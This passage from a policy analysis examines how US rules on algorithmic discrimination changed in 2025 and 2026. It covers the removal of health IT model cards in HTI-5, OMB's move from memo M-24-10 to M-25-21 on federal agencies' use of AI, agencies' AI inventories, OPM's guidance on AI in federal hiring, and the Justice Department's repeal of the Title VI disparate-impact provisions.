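HTI-1 set no minimum standard of accuracy or fairness. A developer that had never tested its model on outside data could mark those results as unavailable and keep its certification. The rule's benefit depended on buyers noticing the missing results and choosing another product, or at least testing the tool themselves.

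The fairness figures probably would not have exposed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a developer that measured fairness against costs could truthfully have reported no bias. The description of the output would have been more useful, because a hospital that read "predicted cost" might have asked whether cost was a good measure of need.

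Mandel, Gottlieb and Mandl (2023) told ONC during the drafting that transparency and reducing bias were essential, but that it was premature to regulate a specific set of data and model attributes.

### The removal of the model cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the source attributes and the risk-management duty, less than a year after developers had to start complying. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Department of Health and Human Services* that the rule takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. Until the rule takes effect, developers formally remain under the old requirements.

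The final rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC had planned to remove 34 and dropped many of those removals, but it still eliminated the model card requirement. The decision support criterion remains in reduced form. Under ONC's proposal, certified software would still have to let hospitals switch on predictive tools that use data such as medications, allergies and clinical notes, but developers would no longer have to explain or manage the risks of the tools they supply.

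ONC gave several reasons for the proposal. Software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, or that the requirement had led any hospital to remove a bad algorithm. In 2024 it had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now believed such benefits were not appearing. Developers also complained that competitors outside the program could sell similar AI without the same duties. ONC also believed the attributes conflicted with Trump's order 14179 on removing barriers to AI.

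The complaint about competitors is fair, since a hospital can buy a predictive tool from a company that has never sought certification. ONC admitted that it lacked the authority to treat all such products alike. The evidence about use is much weaker, because ONC did not report how often clinicians opened the attributes, and no such figure appears to be public. The lack of published evidence means little after less than a year, particularly since HTI-1 did not require anyone to measure use. ONC could have asked the largest developers for their software logs before deciding.

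The California Department of Justice replied that providers want the information. It cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 percent of roughly 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition later tried its own model cards in 36 health systems. This is evidence that providers want the information, but not that they use it, and the respondents belonged to a group that promotes responsible AI. California's inquiry into hospitals does not settle whether providers use the information either, because it began before the federal model cards existed, though it does show how little hospitals knew without them.

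A better objection is that ONC looked for the wrong readers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health AI blog, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main audience was the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A nurse on a night shift has no reason to study a sepsis model's training data, but someone should study it before the hospital starts using the model.

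In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a model from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, and its overall accuracy was well below what Epic had reported. Buyers who were told that a model had no independent test results would have had a reason to run a trial first.

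The cost argument is hard to assess. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That figure covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large hospital systems may well get them, but small hospitals have less bargaining power and fewer people who could interpret the answers. Small hospitals probably also gained the most from having a standard list.

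### Where section 92.210 stands

HTI-5 leaves providers' duty to check their tools unchanged but makes it harder to carry out. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had advertised the disclosures as information that could help clinicians comply with section 92.210. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC now argues that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule. Many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule to cover them. A hospital whose vendor tells it nothing can also more easily argue that its own efforts were reasonable.

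Section 92.210 still appears to be in force. Fifteen states challenged other parts of the 2024 regulation, and in October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi vacated the provisions that treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination (*Tennessee v. Kennedy*). HHS followed with a notice in June 2026. The ruling did not extend to the duties on decision support tools, which California's attorney general cited as current law in February 2026.

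HHS does not appear to have announced any enforcement cases under section 92.210 since the duties to identify tools and reduce risk began in May 2025. By then Trump had already signed Executive Order 14281, which tells agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. HHS could still pursue a case like the one Obermeyer and colleagues described, in which nobody intended the result, but under the order it is more likely to act against a hospital that used a tool to discriminate on purpose.

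For race, the 2024 regulation also relies partly on HHS's older regulations under Title VI, which ban practices with discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. HHS does not appear to have repealed those regulations. If it did, hospitals would still have to look for tools that use race, but it would be much less clear that an unintended racial disparity broke the law.

Patients have less legal recourse than job applicants do. A rejected applicant can bring a disparate-impact case under Title VII without the EEOC's help. Section 1557 uses the enforcement mechanisms of Title VI and three other civil rights statutes, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the Title VI regulations. Some courts have applied the same limit to race claims under Section 1557. In those courts, a patient passed over because of a racially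 biased model can complain to HHS but needs evidence of intentional discrimination to sue the hospital.

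## The government's own AI and the bodies it funds

Federal agencies use AI to process benefit claims, assess travellers and screen applicants for government jobs. The White House can set conditions on these uses without Congress, because the president directs the agencies. Its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) did so with memo M-24-10 in March 2024 and replaced the memo a year later. The government also funds police forces, universities and transit agencies, and for decades it required them to avoid unjustified racial disparities, even unintended ones.

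### How M-24-10 worked

In the first memo, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB required agencies to take extra care with "rights-impacting AI". The term covered AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important services. OMB presumed that AI was rights-impacting if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of certain activities, including job screening, benefit eligibility, tenant screening, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, and risk assessments in policing and immigration. A separate category, safety-impacting AI, included systems that run power grids or drive vehicles.

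Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. Only that officer could decide that a listed use did not qualify, and the decision needed a documented risk assessment.

Suppose an agency wanted to buy software that scores applicants for jobs as claims examiners. Before using it, the agency had to complete five steps:

1. Impact assessment. The agency had to state what it expected to gain, such as faster hiring, and why AI would do the job better than the alternatives. It also had to describe the risks and the quality of the data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, it should not use the software.
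2. Real-world testing. The agency had to test the software in conditions close to those of actual hiring. If the vendor would not share the model, the agency could submit sample applications and study the scores.
3. Independent evaluation. An office that had not helped develop the system had to review the assessment and test results.
4. Assessment of unequal results. The agency had to record whether the data included traits such as race or age, and whether other facts could stand in for them, as employment gaps can for sex. It then had to test whether the model performed much worse for some groups and reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or less equity.
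5. Consultation. The agency had to seek the views of affected people, for example through a public request for comments or a meeting with a federal employees' union.

Once the software was in use, the agency had to monitor it for discrimination, train the staff who used it, and repeat the real-world test at least once a year. If the software led to an applicant's rejection, the agency had to tell the applicant so and explain how to contact the agency. Where practicable, it also had to let these applicants appeal to a person, and let applicants choose a human assessment from the start.

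Step 4 could miss some of the bias it was meant to find. OMB told agencies to compare measures of the model's performance, such as accuracy and precision, across groups. A model that predicted managers' ratings equally well for men and women could pass that comparison and still select far fewer women. The duty to monitor for discrimination was broader, so a careful agency would also have compared selection rates.

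Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Intelligence agencies were exempt from all these practices.

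Trump took office 50 days after the deadline, and OMB replaced the memo on 3 April 2025. Agencies worked under the full requirements for only four months, which was too short to tell whether the requirements reduced discrimination.

### What OMB changed in 2025

The replacement is memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and kept the rule that an agency must stop using AI that does not comply. The main provisions compare as follows:

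| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| When a listed use is presumed to qualify | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | The AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review | Required | Required, and an official must sign to accept the risk |
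| Comparison of performance across groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Discrimination to monitor for | AI-enabled discrimination against protected classes | Possible violations of civil rights law |
| Affected people | Agency must consult them | Agency must offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | Not required |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
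| Choice of a human instead of AI | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The right to appeal is less useful without notice, because a job applicant who does not know that software scored her has no particular reason to ask for a human review.

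OMB also shortened the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Hiring for federal jobs, medical diagnosis and benefit decisions are still on it. Sorelle Friedler and Andrew Selbst note that OMB removed election infrastructure and most of the education uses, such as software that detects cheating or influences admissions. FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* reports that copying a person's voice or likeness without consent was also removed. An agency must still treat the removed uses as high-impact if they meet the general definition, but it no longer presumes that they do.

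Commentators disagree about how much these changes matter. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) stresses that the memos keep chief AI officers, governance boards, public inventories of AI uses, and risk checks for the most consequential systems. On this view, OMB reinforced Biden's framework, and agencies can keep using the expertise they built under it.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, also find the continuity striking. Friedler worked on the Biden memo, so she had some reason to find that it had lasted. But they conclude that OMB deliberately weakened the protections against discrimination, because the words "equity" and "bias" have disappeared altogether and OMB now treats discrimination as a problem only where it is already illegal. The evidence is not clear-cut, because the new memo is about a third shorter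 and some of the cuts could be tidying. For example, with one category instead of two, OMB no longer needed two instructions to monitor systems.

A small edit elsewhere in the memo supports them. Both memos list ways AI can create risk. The 2024 list included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". In 2025 OMB changed this to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new wording drops the reference to effects but is slightly longer, so OMB did not drop it to save words.

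Trump also rejected disparate-impact liability in order 14281. An agency that looks only for violations of civil rights law, and accepts the administration's interpretation of that law, therefore has little reason to look for unintended disparities.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is more worried about uneven implementation. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) argues that OMB has left so much to agencies' discretion that protection will depend on each agency's staff and budget. The Department of Homeland Security has an established process for reviewing risky systems, while the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still writing its procedures. The test for waivers has the same wording in both memos, although Langevin describes the new one as more permissive.

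Brookings is right that the structure of M-24-10 is largely intact. But the critics have the better case on algorithmic discrimination, because the memo's required comparison between groups was the part most likely to reveal it.

In December 2025, OMB told agencies to require "unbiased" AI when buying large language models (memo M-26-04). The word now meant truthful and ideologically neutral answers rather than equal results for different groups.

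### What agencies have reported

Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, 69 percent more than in 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105 percent because it uses a lower count for 2024.

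Brookings found 445 high-impact uses in 2025, compared with 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses the year before. Their share of all uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. Part of the fall came from a change in reporting at NASA, which listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, almost none of them high-impact. Without NASA, the share would have fallen only to about 14 percent.

Brookings could trace just over 200 of the individual AI uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, and 85 percent of them kept a high-impact label. Agencies removed the label from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. One of the nine helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency reasoned that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

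Agencies left out some of the required information about testing, monitoring, appeals or other protections for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use. Some may have had these safeguards in place and not reported them, but the inventories are the public's main way of checking. Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses, had described its safeguards in more detail the year before.

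Agencies compile their own inventories, which is another reason for caution. In December 2023, before either memo was issued, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had submitted one.

Agencies must also report any waivers to OMB under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). In the four compliance plans that Langevin reviewed, the Labor Department and the offender supervision agency expected to grant none, while Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, did not disclose whether they had any.

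An agency may not need a waiver if it decides that a system is not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed 110 uses that fell within the categories presumed to be high-impact but that they had decided were not. Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, some adding detail about safeguards and some removing the high-impact label.

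### When AI is the "principal basis" for a decision

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test is extremely narrow. Friedler thinks it makes little technical sense, because most high-impact AI informs a person who then decides. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to answer.

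The 2024 definition already included the phrase "principal basis." Under that definition, a listed use was presumed to qualify if the AI significantly influenced the outcome, and an agency that disagreed had to justify its position. Now the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the outcome.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent agencies its interpretation of M-25-21 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It concluded that AI that helps evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM thought agencies were being "overly cautious". If an official reviews the results this way, an agency following OPM's advice could use software that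 scores applicants for claims examiner jobs without the pre-use testing, impact assessment and monitoring that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI.

Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told FedScoop that the clear instructions were welcome, but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job. His objection is strongest for software that ranks people. If 500 people apply and an official carefully reviews only the 20 with the highest scores, the official has made an independent decision about those 20, but the other 480 were rejected on the software's score alone. Such a system should still count as high-impact on a strict reading of OPM's conditions, but an agency in a hurry might read them more loosely.

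The exemption also assumes that officials have time for a real review. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If that is also true of hiring offices, officials there could easily end up approving the software's list without really reviewing it.

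### Unequal results in funded programs

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programs and required each funding agency to write regulations to carry out the ban. The Justice Department's regulation went beyond intentional discrimination by barring recipients from running a program in ways that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". Other departments adopted similar language.

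These provisions could apply to software that a police force or a university had bought without intending to discriminate. In September 2023, EPIC asked the Justice Department to investigate whether cities had violated Title VI by spending federal money on ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to possible gunshots. EPIC argued that cities place the sensors disproportionately in Black neighbourhoods, so false alerts send more police there. Under an effects test, investigators could follow much the same three steps as in a Title VII case. If they found a violation and the city refused to correct it, the department could ultimately withdraw its funding.

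The Justice Department removed the effects provisions from its Title VI regulation on 10 December 2025. It relied mainly on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English, which kept many immigrants from getting a licence. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that private individuals could not sue to enforce the effects provisions. It also said that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination. The department argued that a regulation should not ban conduct the statute allows, and that the effects test encouraged recipients to make decisions by race. The administration makes the same argument about race-based decisions under Title VII.

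In *Sandoval*, the Court left the effects provisions in place. It assumed for the sake of argument that they were valid, but noted that they were hard to square with its reading of the statute. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1983), five justices had accepted, in separate opinions, that agencies could write such rules. The department's position is therefore plausible, but the Court has not required it.

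The department issued the rule without publishing a draft for comment, relying on an exception for rules about grants and benefits. A later administration could restore the old text but would have to defend it before a Supreme Court that may well be sceptical.

The repeal weakens disparate-impact claims more than the EEOC's retreat did, because workers can still sue under Title VII. Under Title VI, the disparate-impact test exists only in the regulations, and since *Sandoval* only the government has been able to enforce it. If a police force funded by the Justice Department now uses a biased model without intending to discriminate, neither the department nor the people affected can challenge it under that test.

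The rule applies only to the Justice Department's funding. Other departments have to amend their own Title VI regulations, and HHS, whose regulation matters for hospitals under Section 1557, does not appear to have done so. In Executive Order 14281, Trump told the attorney general to start repealing such provisions at every agency, so more repeals are likely.

### Transportation

Transportation was one of the three fields that OSTP named in question 12, but it received the least federal action. In order 14110, Biden asked the Department of Transportation mainly to study AI and seek advice on using it safely. In May 2024, the department's research agency issued its own request for information on the opportunities and challenges of AI in transportation. The department does not appear to have followed it with any rule on algorithmic discrimination.

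In M-24-10, OMB named transportation among the critical services in its definition of rights-impacting AI, so a federal agency that used AI to decide who could get a transport service would have had to check for unequal results. The 2025 definition does not mention transportation. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact still includes traffic control and the movement of vehicles, but only because of the danger of physical injury.

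Most public transport is run by local agencies, so Title VI matters more than either memo. The Department of Transportation's regulation had its own effects test, which the Justice Department's rule did not amend. In a 2012 circular, the department's transit branch told large transit agencies to analyse major service changes and fare changes for their effects on minority riders before adopting them. A bus agency might, for example, choose which routes to cut using software that estimates demand from phone app payments. If Black riders are more likely to pay in cash, the software will underestimate demand on their routes. The analysis could reveal this even if nobody at the agency understood the software, because it examines who loses service, however the agency chose the routes.

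This protection is older than question 12 and was not designed for AI. It also relies on the kind of effects test that the administration wants to repeal. Even while the regulation remains in force, under order 14281 the department must treat enforcing it as a low priority, and after *Sandoval* a rider who loses her bus service cannot sue to enforce it.
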